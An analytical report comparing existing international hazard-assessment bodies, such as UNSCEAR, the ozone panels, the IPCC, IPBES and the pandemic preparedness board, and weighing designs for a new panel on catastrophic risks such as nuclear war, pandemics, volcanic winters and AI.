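# Coordinating Existing Hazard Assessment Bodies or Creating a New Catastrophic-Risk Panel

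## What would a panel on all catastrophic risks be for?

A cross-hazard panel is a proposed international body that would advise governments on the combined range of catastrophic risks: nuclear war, pandemics, large volcanic eruptions, climate change, artificial intelligence and anything else that could kill on that scale. No such body exists. Governments rely instead on separate assessment bodies, which are standing groups of experts who report on existing research and usually do none of their own. These bodies cover radiation, the ozone layer, climate change, biodiversity, pandemics and, most recently, AI. None of them is responsible for advising a government whether its next billion dollars would do more against engineered viruses or against a worldwide harvest failure.

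In 2021 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for an effort to define and identify the extreme, catastrophic and existential risks facing humanity. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, responded with a short study, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023). It is the closest thing to an official first attempt at a cross-hazard list, and most of the terms used below come from it or from the literature review it draws on.

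### Definitions and thresholds

A global catastrophic risk is one that could kill a large share of humanity or do comparable damage worldwide. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or a permanent worldwide collapse. Most writers treat existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks.

The share of people who must die for an event to count as a global catastrophe is a matter of convention. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) reviews the thresholds that have been proposed. An early book used 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm proposed 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people today, and this has remained the usual threshold. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues argued for 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, to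 distinguish unprecedented catastrophes from those that people have already lived through.

Sundaram and Mani call the 10% threshold arbitrary, as do Stauffer and colleagues, who use it anyway. It is a high bar. COVID-19 killed between 6 and 20 million people, roughly 0.1% of humanity, and the 1918 influenza killed 5.4% on the highest estimate. The Black Death is one of the few events that scholars place above the threshold. Critics also point out that the definition gives no time frame, so it is unclear whether 800 million deaths over fifty years would count. They add that a death toll leaves out social and ecological damage. One alternative defines a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the whole human system. That is closer to what people fear, but it would be hard to write into a mandate, the legal text that says what a body may examine and for whom.

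The choice of threshold, even if arbitrary, strongly affects which risks a panel would cover. In October 2026 a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a comparison of global threats that used a much lower threshold: one billion disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death) that policy could still avert by 2100. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that this equals about two COVID-19 pandemics. Seventeen threats made the list, including nuclear war but also smoking, high blood pressure and income inequality. Obesity had the largest avoidable burden, at 23.1 billion disability-adjusted life years. A panel with that threshold in its mandate would spend much of its time on chronic disease.

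### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Risk has three parts. The hazard is the harmful process, exposure is what lies in its path, and vulnerability is how easily that is damaged. One example of a hazard is a volcanic eruption of magnitude 7 or more, which Stauffer and colleagues give a one-in-six chance per century. The gases rise high into the atmosphere and form aerosols that reflect sunlight. The surface cools, rainfall drops, and the effects can last a decade or longer. Whether this becomes a global catastrophe depends on the crops and people exposed, how much food is stored, and whether trade continues. One estimate in the study is that between 1 and 2.9 billion people would get fewer calories in the immediate aftermath.

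Soot from burning cities after a nuclear war would block sunlight in much the same way, and the study cites an estimate of up to 5 billion deaths from hunger. So a geological hazard and a military one both threaten the world's food supply. Separate panels of volcanologists and weapons specialists could each do excellent work without ever asking how long the world could feed itself on reduced harvests. This is probably the best scientific reason for looking across hazards.

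The size of a hazard can also be a poor guide to the damage it would do. Sundaram and Mani describe research, with Mani as lead author, on places where shipping lanes, submarine cables and other critical systems cluster near volcanoes. A moderate eruption there might cause global damage that a larger one elsewhere would not.

### The 2023 study of escalating hazards

Stauffer and colleagues started from the Hazard Information Profiles, a catalogue in which UNDRR and the International Science Council had described 302 hazards of eight types, from floods to food contamination to cyberattacks. After reviewing the literature on catastrophic risk, they surveyed specialists from expert groups linked to UNDRR, asking which of the 302 could escalate to a global or existential catastrophe and how. They used 254 of the responses. Experts could challenge the approach and the results in two online consultations,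 one before the survey and one after it.

Ten hazards came out on top:

- gases and aerosols from volcanic eruptions
- deadly pandemics
- microbes that resist antimicrobial drugs
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and the nuclear winter that could follow their use
- harmful radiation from other sources, such as reactor accidents
- breakdowns of infrastructure such as power grids and communication networks
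- attacks on the "internet of things" (networked everyday devices), or failures of it
- international armed conflict
- damage that war does to the environment

The team selected hazards by the share of respondents who said the hazard could escalate. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict said it could, so it scored 100%. Flash floods scored 49%, with 38 respondents saying they could escalate and 39 saying they could not. The team dropped any hazard with fewer than five responses.

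That rule is weak because it measures how far people agree, not how likely or how large a catastrophe would be. With a floor of five responses, a hazard that all five respondents thought dangerous would be chosen over one that 70 out of 77 did. Some of the results look odd for this reason. The passage on algal blooms describes dead fish, poisoned shellfish and losses to fish farms, but doesn't explain how these could lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. Asteroids, a standard topic in the catastrophic-risk literature, are not among the ten. The paper does say that the order of the list implies no ranking and that the list is not exhaustive. The list was meant mainly as a basis for working out what escalating hazards have in common, such as global reach, rapid cascades from one system to another, and the power to overwhelm emergency services. The claim that only a small minority of catalogued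 hazards could plausibly end in global catastrophe seems safe, but the selection of these particular ten seems unreliable.

Respondents also said the catalogue lacked climate change and AI. Stauffer and colleagues treat both as processes that create or amplify other hazards. Climate change worsens extreme weather, disrupts food systems and makes pandemics more likely. It also makes infrastructure costlier to maintain, which leaves less capacity for unrelated emergencies. AI could help someone design a pathogen, speed up a military crisis or crash an economy, and they add that it may be an existential risk in its own right. Their examples of powerful systems (ChatGPT, Gato and Bing Chat) were current in early 2023. By July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI was warning of catastrophic risks from unchecked progress, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic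 risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

Amplifiers, or risks that make other risks worse, are hard for separate bodies to assess. Climate scientists can estimate future warming and AI specialists can determine what models can do, but the danger of an AI-designed virus depends partly on its biology.

### Four different jobs

It is easy to ask a catastrophic-risk body to do everything. At least four jobs are involved, and they call for different people and powers:

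- Assessing the science means establishing what research shows about how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it could be and how sure anyone can be.
- Monitoring preparedness means checking whether countries hold the vaccines, food reserves and working plans that they say they hold.
- Coordinating agencies means settling who does what and making sure that information travels between them.
- Responding to emergencies means sending people, money and supplies.

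Stauffer and colleagues discuss two disasters that show why the difference matters. In the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, the World Health Organization and the affected countries recognised the danger late, surveillance was weak, and more than 11,000 people died. An independent investigation of the 2011 Fukushima disaster found communication failures between regulators, the plant's operator and the government. A better review of the scientific literature would not have fixed these problems.

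A cross-hazard panel would do the first job, assessment. There is a case for not giving it the others. If it also ran emergency responses or graded national plans, it would soon be assessing risks that its own performance affected, and governments would have more reason to pressure it.

Assessing risks also differs from asking people what worries them. For the 2026 edition of its Global Risk Report, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries about 28 risks. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that respondents ranked large-scale war 16 places higher for imminence than in the 2024 edition, and biological risks eight places lower. The UN's explanation for the drop in biological risks is that attention has moved on six years after COVID-19. Such a survey shows where political attention is going, but it contains no evidence that pandemics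 have become less likely.

The Lancet commission came closer to a real assessment by modelling most of its threats. It had no historical record from which to model the two that it rated as carrying "extinction potential", which were nuclear war followed by famine and the malicious use of AI. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) explains that for these the commission relied on a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which 89 "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records) and 80 subject experts estimated the odds of catastrophe by 2100. The superforecasters put extinction through AI at 0.4%, and the AI specialists put it at 3%, more than seven times as high. The commission left out supervolcanoes as too improbable this century, while the UNDRR study included volcanic gases among its ten. Both choices may be defensible, since a magnitude 7 eruption is smaller and much more frequent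 than a supervolcanic one, but a government comparing the two lists has nobody to ask about the difference. The commission itself wants a permanent monitor of global health threats.

### The range of designs

Five designs could fill the gap, and each asks more of governments than the one before.

1. Existing bodies adopt shared definitions and appoint liaison staff. The hazard catalogue is a working example. UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025) describes its latest revision, in which 330 authors and reviewers from more than 150 organisations settled on 281 hazards.
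2. Two or more bodies write an occasional joint report when their subjects overlap, then go back to their separate work.
3. A permanent coordinating layer, meaning a small secretariat or committee, joins up the existing bodies, which keep their own mandates and experts.
4. A synthesis panel borrows experts from the existing bodies and publishes regular synthesis reports, which draw together findings that those bodies have already published.
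5. A standalone panel has its own mandate, budget and appointed experts, and covers all catastrophic hazards.

These options overlap, since even a standalone panel would need the shared definitions. The largest difference is between the synthesis panel and the standalone panel. A synthesis panel can only combine existing assessments, so its reports would omit any hazard that has no assessment body. A standalone panel could commission its own review of that hazard, but creating the panel would take a long negotiation, and it would then duplicate some existing work.

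### How to judge them

Three of the tests for these designs come from research on why governments use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues argue that advice influences decisions only when its users find it all of credible, relevant and legitimate. Credible advice is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Relevant advice, which they call "salient", arrives in time to inform a choice the user faces. Legitimate advice comes from a process the user considers fair and unbiased. The same team restated the argument in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the version later writers usually cite.

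The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s addressed questions that held little interest for its main audience, the parties to the biodiversity convention, and they largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took great care over credibility in its early years, but participants from developing countries asked why so few of their scientists were involved.

Catastrophic risk looks difficult on each count. Cash and colleagues note that credibility is hard to establish where uncertainty is large, because opponents of a finding will emphasise the uncertainty. They also observe that users who cannot check the science judge it by the record of the organisation behind it. A new panel would not have such a record. Legitimacy may be even harder to establish. Sundaram and Mani found that authors in the United States and Britain account for 64.8% of the literature on existential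 and global catastrophic risk, against 3.4% for South America and 1.1% for Africa. A panel that simply recruited the best-known researchers would repeat the climate panel's early mistake.

Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015) argue in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces* that the three tests are vaguely defined and that people use them in different senses. The evidence in the 2002 paper comes from water management, farming, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, where users find out within a season or a few years whether the advice was good, but nobody gets that feedback on nuclear winter. Still, researchers have applied the tests to bodies much like the ones at issue here. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies them to how WHO sets up its expert committees.

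Another objection to these criteria comes from *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, which draws on more than seventy interviews with policy-makers in urban water and concludes that the three criteria mostly reflect scientists' views. The policy-makers cared about whether advice was applicable, comprehensive, timely and accessible. This suggests two further tests, which are whether a design covers interactions between hazards and hazards that no existing body handles, and whether it produces advice quickly enough. The Lancet commission's report of October 2026 took its odds of extinction through AI from forecasts made in 2022, a very long gap for a field that changes so fast.

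The remaining considerations are cost and independence. Cost includes both money and the working time of a limited pool of specialists, many of whom already serve on other panels. Independence means that neither governments nor companies can steer the findings. A coordinating layer or synthesis panel also needs independence from its parent bodies, which may dislike a finding that their own hazard ranks low. Independence is in tension with legitimacy. Governments trust a text more readily when their delegates have agreed every sentence of the summary, but this procedure, known as line-by-line approval, also gives each government a chance to soften the text.

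## How do the existing assessment bodies reach their findings?

Of the existing bodies, only the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, use line-by-line approval. Experts on radiation, the ozone layer and pandemics advise governments without it. The bodies also differ in who picks the experts and who asks the questions, and these choices explain much of what each can deliver and how quickly.

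### Radiation: delegations of scientists

In 1955, when fallout from weapons tests was spreading around the world, the UN General Assembly founded the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). Each member state sends its own scientists. The Assembly has since enlarged the committee four times, from 15 states to 31. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states belong (all except Israel and North Korea), so their specialists review the same evidence together.

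The committee sets most of its own questions in a five-year programme of work, though the General Assembly can ask for more. The UN Information Service in Vienna notes that the committee does not deal with nuclear safety or emergency planning. Its remit includes estimating what a given radiation dose does to a human body, but not how likely a reactor is to fail or a war is to start.

UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2024) describes a typical evaluation, on new cancers that appear years after radiotherapy for a first one. The committee endorsed the plan in 2019. A group of 37 experts from 17 countries then reviewed the research, and four of them served as critical reviewers. Observers came from the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Commission on Radiological Protection, a non-governmental body that recommends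 dose limits. After many comments, the group revised its text substantially, and the national delegations discussed and approved it in May 2024. These sessions are closed, and the one in June 2025, for example, was open only to people UNSCEAR had invited (UNSCEAR, 2025). The finished reports go to the General Assembly, and UN agencies use them to write safety standards, which in turn inform national law.

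UNSCEAR is unusually strict about cause and effect. A report it approved in 2012, part of its series *Sources, Effects and Risks of Ionizing Radiation*, distinguishes attributing an effect to radiation from inferring a risk. To attribute an effect, the committee wants an observed increase in disease that other causes cannot explain. To infer a risk, it estimates harm, which may never be observable, from the dose people received and risk factors from studies of more heavily exposed groups, such as the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

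The Chernobyl accident of 1986 produced examples of both. Acute radiation sickness struck 134 plant staff and emergency workers, of whom 28 died within months, and UNSCEAR attributes those deaths to radiation without reservation. Thyroid cancer was harder to attribute. In its *Evaluation of data on thyroid cancer* (2017), UNSCEAR counted about 19,000 cases between 1991 and 2015 among people in the affected regions who had been under 18 at the time of the accident. It estimated that radiation caused about a quarter of the cases among those who were not evacuated, but the share could be from 7% to 50%. UNSCEAR declined to project a death toll for the millions of people who received low doses, because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable.

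After the 2011 Fukushima accident, ultrasound screening found a substantial number of thyroid cancers in children. UNSCEAR attributes the excess to the sensitivity of the screening. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, UNSCEAR reasoned that children exposed before the age of five showed a large excess after Chernobyl but none in Fukushima, and that the cancers appeared within one to three years in Fukushima but took four or five after Chernobyl. Tsuda and colleagues concluded in 2016 that screening was unlikely to explain the excess. Little (2026), in slides hosted by the International Commission on Radiological Protection, notes that their study has drawn heavy criticism and considers the other studies of health effects in Fukushima uninformative so far.

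The committee estimated that radiation could cause about 16 to 50 thyroid cancers among girls exposed in the womb or up to the age of five, but calculated that statistical analysis could not detect an excess that small. When UNSCEAR reports no "discernible" increase, it means that any increase would be too small to detect. Critics complain that journalists and the public take this to mean that there is no risk.

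A cross-hazard panel could adopt this distinction almost unchanged. Findings on nuclear winter and an engineered pandemic would both be labeled entirely as inferred, because nobody has observed either, and readers would know what kind of evidence they had. Refusing to give totals would work less well, because a panel that gives no number wherever the evidence is thin can't help a government compare a volcanic winter with a war.

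UNSCEAR also costs very little to run, and in 2026 it nearly stopped working. *Audit of United Nations Environment Programme secretariat functions* (2026), by the UN's internal auditors (OIOS), puts UNSCEAR's regular budget for 2025 at $1,193,800. The secretariat in Vienna has eight posts. By March 2026 four were vacant, partly because of a UN-wide hiring freeze, and a fifth staff member was on long-term sick leave. A trust fund had been temporarily paying two key people, but by the end of that month it held only $3,651. The committee postponed its May 2026 session, and four evaluations had run one or two years late.

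The committee has also been in dispute with its host, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which provides its secretariat. In June 2025 the committee told the General Assembly that UNEP seemed to be moving from administrative support towards treating the committee's science as part of its own programme. OIOS found that the main document on how the two should work together was a largely outdated memorandum from 1977. The committee's officers had also complained of late and inadequate funds, but OIOS found that UN headquarters had released the money on time and in full. In December 2025 the General Assembly reaffirmed the committee's independence and asked the Secretary-General for other hosting options, in the resolution *Efectos de las radiaciones atómicas* (2025) ("Effects of atomic radiation"). A coordinating layer hosted by a larger agency could run into similar problems.

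### Ozone: panels that answer to a treaty

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, makes scientific advice a legal duty. Under Article 6 the parties must review their controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and must convene expert panels at least a year before each review. There are now three:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer and on the chemicals in the atmosphere.
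- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops, ecosystems and materials.
- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel works out which substitutes exist, what they cost and how soon industries could switch.

Before each round of assessment, the parties to the treaty agree on a list of questions. The panels' co-chairs recruit authors, many of them nominated by governments, and outside experts review the drafts. For the science report, the scientists finalize the executive summary at a meeting. Governments then receive the reports and decide what to do about the treaty's controls, but they don't edit the findings.

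The science panel takes its questions from the same parties each round, which keeps them narrow enough to answer. For the 2022 round, the parties asked how spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would affect the ozone layer, and the panel wrote a chapter on it. The parties did not ask whether the particles would shift monsoon rains or cut harvests. Large volcanic eruptions put similar particles in the stratosphere, so a cross-hazard panel would want the chapter's chemistry, but it would have to get the effects on food from another source.

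The four-year cycle gives researchers a date to aim for and governments a regular occasion to tighten the rules. Some questions need answers sooner, so the technology panel also reports every year. It examines requests for exemptions and estimates how much developing countries will need from the treaty's fund over the next three years.

The parties can also send the panels urgent questions. In May 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas once common in insulating foam, had been rising since 2012. By November the parties had asked the science and technology panels to explain the increase, and during 2019 the technology panel identified new foam production as the most likely source. The parties already had panels to ask, and they got an answer within about a year. Emissions soon fell, though probably more because of enforcement in China, where other researchers had traced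 much of the gas, than because of any panel report.

The treaty pays for only a small part of this work. Its trust fund mostly covers travel for experts from developing countries, while universities, government laboratories and companies pay most participants' salaries. Some members of the technology panel work in the industries concerned, so they know things about manufacturing that academics don't, but they may also have a financial interest in the panel's findings.

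The routine of agreed questions, a deadline and an optional follow-up would suit almost any cross-hazard design. The legal duty behind it is harder to reproduce, because no treaty obliges governments to review their catastrophic-risk policy every four years.

### Climate and biodiversity: assessments that governments own

The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP founded the IPCC in 1988. Its plenary, the meeting of all member governments, now has 195 members. Hughes, in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, draws on more than 40 interviews and on her own observation of meetings to advise the designers of a panel on antimicrobial resistance. A report goes through five main steps:

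1. The plenary decides to produce it and elects a bureau of experts to lead the work.
2. Governments approve the outline.
3. Governments, observer organisations and the bureau nominate authors. The bureau members responsible for each working group choose among them, looking for the right expertise and a balance of regions and sexes.
4. The authors assess the published research over several years, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts.
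5. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

Each IPCC assessment takes five to eight years, and no single budget covers it. The authors are unpaid, and the Geneva secretariat has only about 15 staff. A trust fund of several million Swiss francs a year pays for meetings and for travel from poorer countries. Each working group has its own support unit, which does most of the day-to-day work of supporting the assessment. The government of the group's developed-country co-chair pays for the unit, which usually sits in the co-chair's own institution. Hughes finds that, as a result, these institutions' ideas and research networks have dominated the reports.

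Governments established IPBES in 2012 and based much of its design on the IPCC. It has 153 member states, according to *12th Session of the IPBES Plenary and Stakeholder Day* (2026), a report by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. The members elect a bureau to handle administration and a separate panel of 25 experts, who oversee the science and serve three-year terms. Topics come from governments, biodiversity treaties and interested groups. At the February 2026 session in Manchester, delegates considered four topics (pollution, poverty, cities and climate change) but postponed the choice, partly for lack of money. The United States had announced that it would withdraw, and the chair said IPBES needed to raise another $2.5 million a year. Britain had contributed £1.3 million in 2025 and pledged £500,000 for 2026.

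An IPBES assessment normally takes four years. The business and biodiversity assessment, which delegates approved in Manchester, was the first on a fast track and took a little more than two. Its authors still had to respond to over 6,000 review comments. Some participants worried that the shorter schedule strained experts and gave governments too little time to comment, while others saw it as a way to keep up with events. A panel covering AI or synthetic biology would need to work at least that fast.

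### Does line-by-line approval weaken the findings?

IPCC decisions require consensus, so the final text, Hughes explains, has to accommodate every strongly held objection that someone voices. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates approving the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions removed figures that sorted emissions by countries' income, along with much of the draft text on international cooperation. In Manchester, IPBES delegates argued over whether to publish sector-by-sector figures for the public and private money that harms nature. Some countries wanted to show how large the sums were, and others strongly opposed it. Delay is another tactic. In 1995 a US industry group appeared to be working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations to slow approval of the IPCC's science summary, and outside groups lost the right to intervene in those sessions.

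Defenders of the procedure say it gives governments ownership of the findings, because a government can't easily dispute facts in the next treaty negotiation once its officials have reviewed the draft, consulted their ministries and agreed the wording. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave governments a common basis for negotiating the climate convention, which they adopted two years later. Delegates don't rewrite the underlying chapters, although authors may correct these to match the approved summary. The income figures cut from the summary in Berlin stayed in the full report. Approval can also add material. The IPBES summary on business mentions degrowth and other alternatives to conventional measures of prosperity because member governments repeatedly asked for it to.

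The claim that approval binds governments is only partly convincing. Approval may stop them from contesting agreed facts in negotiations, but it doesn't make them act on the findings or remain members. The United States was a founding member of IPBES and later chose to leave. After ten years of approved summaries, Latin American and Caribbean governments told the Manchester session that getting assessments used was among the platform's greatest challenges. Much of the evidence that approval gives governments a sense of ownership comes from people who take part in the process and have reason to value it.

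Governments have acted on the ozone panels' reports for more than thirty years without approving any of the text, so their approval isn't essential for a report to be used. Ozone is an imperfect comparison for climate, though, because a fairly small number of companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals and found substitutes, while fossil fuels are used throughout the economy. Governments may want more control over the text when more is at stake.

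Government approval of the text seems to remove comparisons between countries, such as who emits, who pays and who subsidises, more readily than it removes physical science. That is a serious drawback for catastrophic risk, where many of the important findings would concern a few identifiable states. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and under a consensus rule any of them that belonged to the panel could hold up a sentence about how much soot its arsenal might put into the atmosphere. A cross-hazard panel could borrow the rest of the procedure, letting governments approve the questions and comment on drafts, but leave the final wording to the experts. Governments might then feel less ownership of the findings, but that would probably be a smaller loss than the content removed if delegates edited the text.

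### Pandemics: judging preparedness

WHO and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018, and their heads jointly convene it. Its members include specialists in veterinary epidemiology, economics and human rights, and some are agency heads or former political leaders. In 2019, months before COVID-19, the Board warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic.

The Board judges how ready the world is, so its work differs from that of the scientific bodies. It uses 90 indicators in three groups, which cover the risk of outbreaks, preparedness for them and the damage they do. For GPMB's *A World on the Edge* (2026), it drew on global databases, national reports, published studies and institutional reviews, and sorted trends into improving, worsening and unclear. It also examined six international health emergencies of the past decade and found, for example, that mpox vaccines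 took almost two years to reach affected low-income countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) gives the overall verdict that the world is no safer from pandemics than it was ten years ago.

Assessing whether the world is prepared requires a standard, such as how fast vaccines ought to arrive, and choosing that standard is partly a political decision, whereas the question of whether radiation caused a child's thyroid cancer does not depend on policy. Much of the evidence on preparedness comes from the governments being assessed, and the findings go out of date as soon as a country cuts a budget or lets a stockpile expire.

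Measures of preparedness can be wrong. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a separate scorecard, ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries in the world. Both then suffered very high death tolls from COVID-19. The index gave a lot of weight to laboratories and written plans, and had no good way to measure how leaders would behave under pressure. Governments still need preparedness monitoring, but they have reason to treat the scores with caution.

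In its final report, the Board, whose mandate ends in 2026, asks for a permanent, independent monitor. The Independent Panel, which reviewed the response to COVID-19 under Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, also urged leaders in *A World Safer* (2026) to endorse a single monitoring mechanism at a UN meeting that September. Countries at the meeting could not agree on a declaration by consensus. Cullinan (2026) reports in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* that the General Assembly adopted one on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. An alliance of civil society groups welcomed the vote but found "few concrete, measurable or time-bound commitments" in the text, which makes the declaration a weak basis for a permanent monitor.

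A cross-hazard panel could learn from the Board's bluntness and speed. It should be wary of the Board's link to its founders, WHO and the World Bank, which run much of the system the Board judges. The Board's indicators would not transfer, because measures such as the time a vaccine takes to reach patients have no equivalent for a volcanic eruption.

The One Health High-Level Expert Panel, which began work in 2021, is closer to the scientific bodies. "One Health" is the idea that the health of people, animals and ecosystems has to be managed together, and the panel advises WHO, UNEP, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health. According to Edwards and Goh's *Lessons learnt from other scientific panels on, or related to, human health*, the four agencies issue a public call for candidates and choose the members jointly, the experts serve unpaid and in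 a personal capacity, and the secretariat rotates among the agencies.

The One Health panel is the closest existing model for a coordinating layer, and its record is modest. Its main achievement is a definition of One Health that organisations around the world have adopted, which helps because agencies can't combine their findings if they mean different things by the same term. But the panel can only advise, and Edwards and Goh could not establish whether it has its own funding channel. It was also asking how its four parent agencies would handle their overlapping responsibilities. When four agencies are in charge, each can easily assume that another will pay or act.

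Edwards and Goh compared six health-related panels and found their structures so similar that they concluded internal structure may matter less than a panel's position among the organisations around it. The structures of the wider group in the table below differ far more, especially in who controls the final text.

| Body | Founder | Who picks the experts | Who sets the questions | Who reviews and approves the text | How often it reports | Money |
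|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR (radiation) | UN General Assembly, 1955 | 31 member states | The committee; the Assembly can add requests | Critical reviewers, then national delegations of scientists | Yearly to the Assembly; major evaluations take about five years | $1,193,800 regular budget in 2025, plus a nearly empty trust fund |
| Ozone panels | Parties to the Montreal Protocol, under the 1987 treaty | Co-chairs, often from government nominations | Treaty parties | Outside reviewers, then the experts themselves | Every four years; technology panel yearly | Treaty fund for travel; employers pay most salaries |
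| IPCC (climate) | World Meteorological Organization and UNEP, 1988 | Elected bureau, from nominations | 195 governments | Experts and governments review; governments approve the summary line by line | Every five to eight years, with special reports between | Trust fund, support units that host governments pay for, unpaid authors |
| IPBES (biodiversity) | Governments, 2012 | Expert panel of 25, which members elect, oversees selection | 153 governments, after requests from treaties and others | As at the IPCC | About four years per assessment; two on the fast track | Voluntary contributions; $2.5 million a year short |
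| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board | WHO and World Bank, 2018 | The two founders | The Board, within its mandate | The Board | Regular reports until its mandate ends in 2026 | WHO houses the secretariat |
| One Health High-Level Expert Panel | Four international agencies, 2021 | The agencies, after a public call | The agencies and the panel | The panel; its advice binds nobody | No fixed cycle | The agencies; experts unpaid |

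## Which catastrophic hazards do the existing bodies leave uncovered?

The assessment bodies described so far cover only a few of the hazards that could cause a global catastrophe. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), researched in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation, maps the treaties, agencies and expert networks that deal with eight kinds of hazard, including asteroids, nuclear war, very large eruptions and "unknown risks". It found plenty of international law on climate change and nuclear weapons, most of it weakly enforced, but almost none on solar geoengineering or catastrophic uses of AI. Its broadest finding was that there is "no central body empowered to coordinate responses" to these risks or to foresee them.

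The map covers governance, which is broader than assessment. Climate change has the world's largest assessment body, but according to the paper, its governance has failed to prevent dangerous warming. The gap sizes are the paper's own judgements, and the map omits severe space weather.

Some of the mapping is now out of date, because the UN has since set up scientific panels on AI and on the effects of nuclear war, and the asteroid warning system issued its first formal alert in 2025. The finding about a central body still holds. The UN's Global Risk Report looks across hazards, but it is based on a survey of opinion. *A system under stress* (Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, 2026) criticizes governments for still assigning forests, oceans and emissions to separate agencies.

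The remaining gaps are of three kinds, and they need different remedies:

- **No body.** Nobody has the job of assessing the hazard for governments.
- **Mandate stops short.** A body covers the hazard, but its work ends before the catastrophic cases.
- **Shared vulnerability.** Several hazards would damage the same system, such as the food supply, and no hazard body is responsible for that system.

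### Nuclear war

UNSCEAR's remit covers fallout but not blast, fire, climate or famine. The UN's last study of the wider effects of nuclear war dates from the late 1980s. In December 2024 the General Assembly decided to update it and created an independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War. The panel's terms of reference are the Assembly's resolution 79/238, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024). The Secretary-General appoints 21 unpaid members after a public call for candidates. They examine physical effects and social consequences at local, regional and planetary scale, over days, weeks and decades. The panel can also commission new studies, including modelling, which most assessment bodies don't do. The Assembly will consider its final report in 2027.

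The nuclear-armed states split over the UN panel on the effects of nuclear war. *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (Reaching Critical Will, 2024) reports that 144 states voted for it in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, and only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. China voted in favour, while the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained. The full Assembly then adopted the resolution by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions, according to its voting record. Because the resolution needed only a majority, the three opponents could not block the panel as they could have in a body that works by consensus. They can still dismiss its findings, and the nuclear-armed states, which know the most about their own arsenals, may choose not to help.

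*Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025) describes the three working groups of the panel Cetto chairs. One studies explosions, fires, radiation and climate. Another covers direct harm to people, farming and ecosystems. The third studies how economies, governments and infrastructure are affected as one failure leads to another. Some panellists sit on more than one group, and a scientific secretary looks for gaps between them. Much of the third group's work would apply equally to a volcanic winter, so the panel already does part of the work of a cross-hazard panel.

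The panel first met in September 2025. In April 2026 it consulted governments, scientists and civil society in New York, and Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) records calls there for regular contact with outside experts. The panel was still working in November, when Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with weapons, published *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), which argues that somebody must also make sure the findings inform policy.

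The panel's mandate covers the effects of a nuclear war but not its likelihood, and governments need both to compare nuclear war with other risks. The resolution also makes no provision for updates after 2027. More than 35 years passed between the last UN study and the new panel, and there could be another gap that long.

### Asteroids

Asteroids are probably the best-covered hazard of all. The UN endorsed two groups in 2013, and Koschny, Fast and Kofler (2024), in *About the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)*, explain how they divide the work:

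1. Members of the International Asteroid Warning Network find and track objects and calculate their orbits.
2. If an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 20 years, the network issues an alert. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) passes it to every member state.
3. If the object is larger than about 50 metres and has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which consists mainly of space agencies, works out how to study or deflect it.

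The alert procedure had its first real use on 29 January 2025, when UNOOSA formally notified all member states after the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth reached 1.3%, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *near earth asteroids*. A week later the mission planners met, put the chance at 1.6% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres, and decided to keep watching. SMPAG's *Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* reports that astronomers had ruled out the impact before the end of February. An asteroid of that size could devastate a city but would not threaten civilisation.

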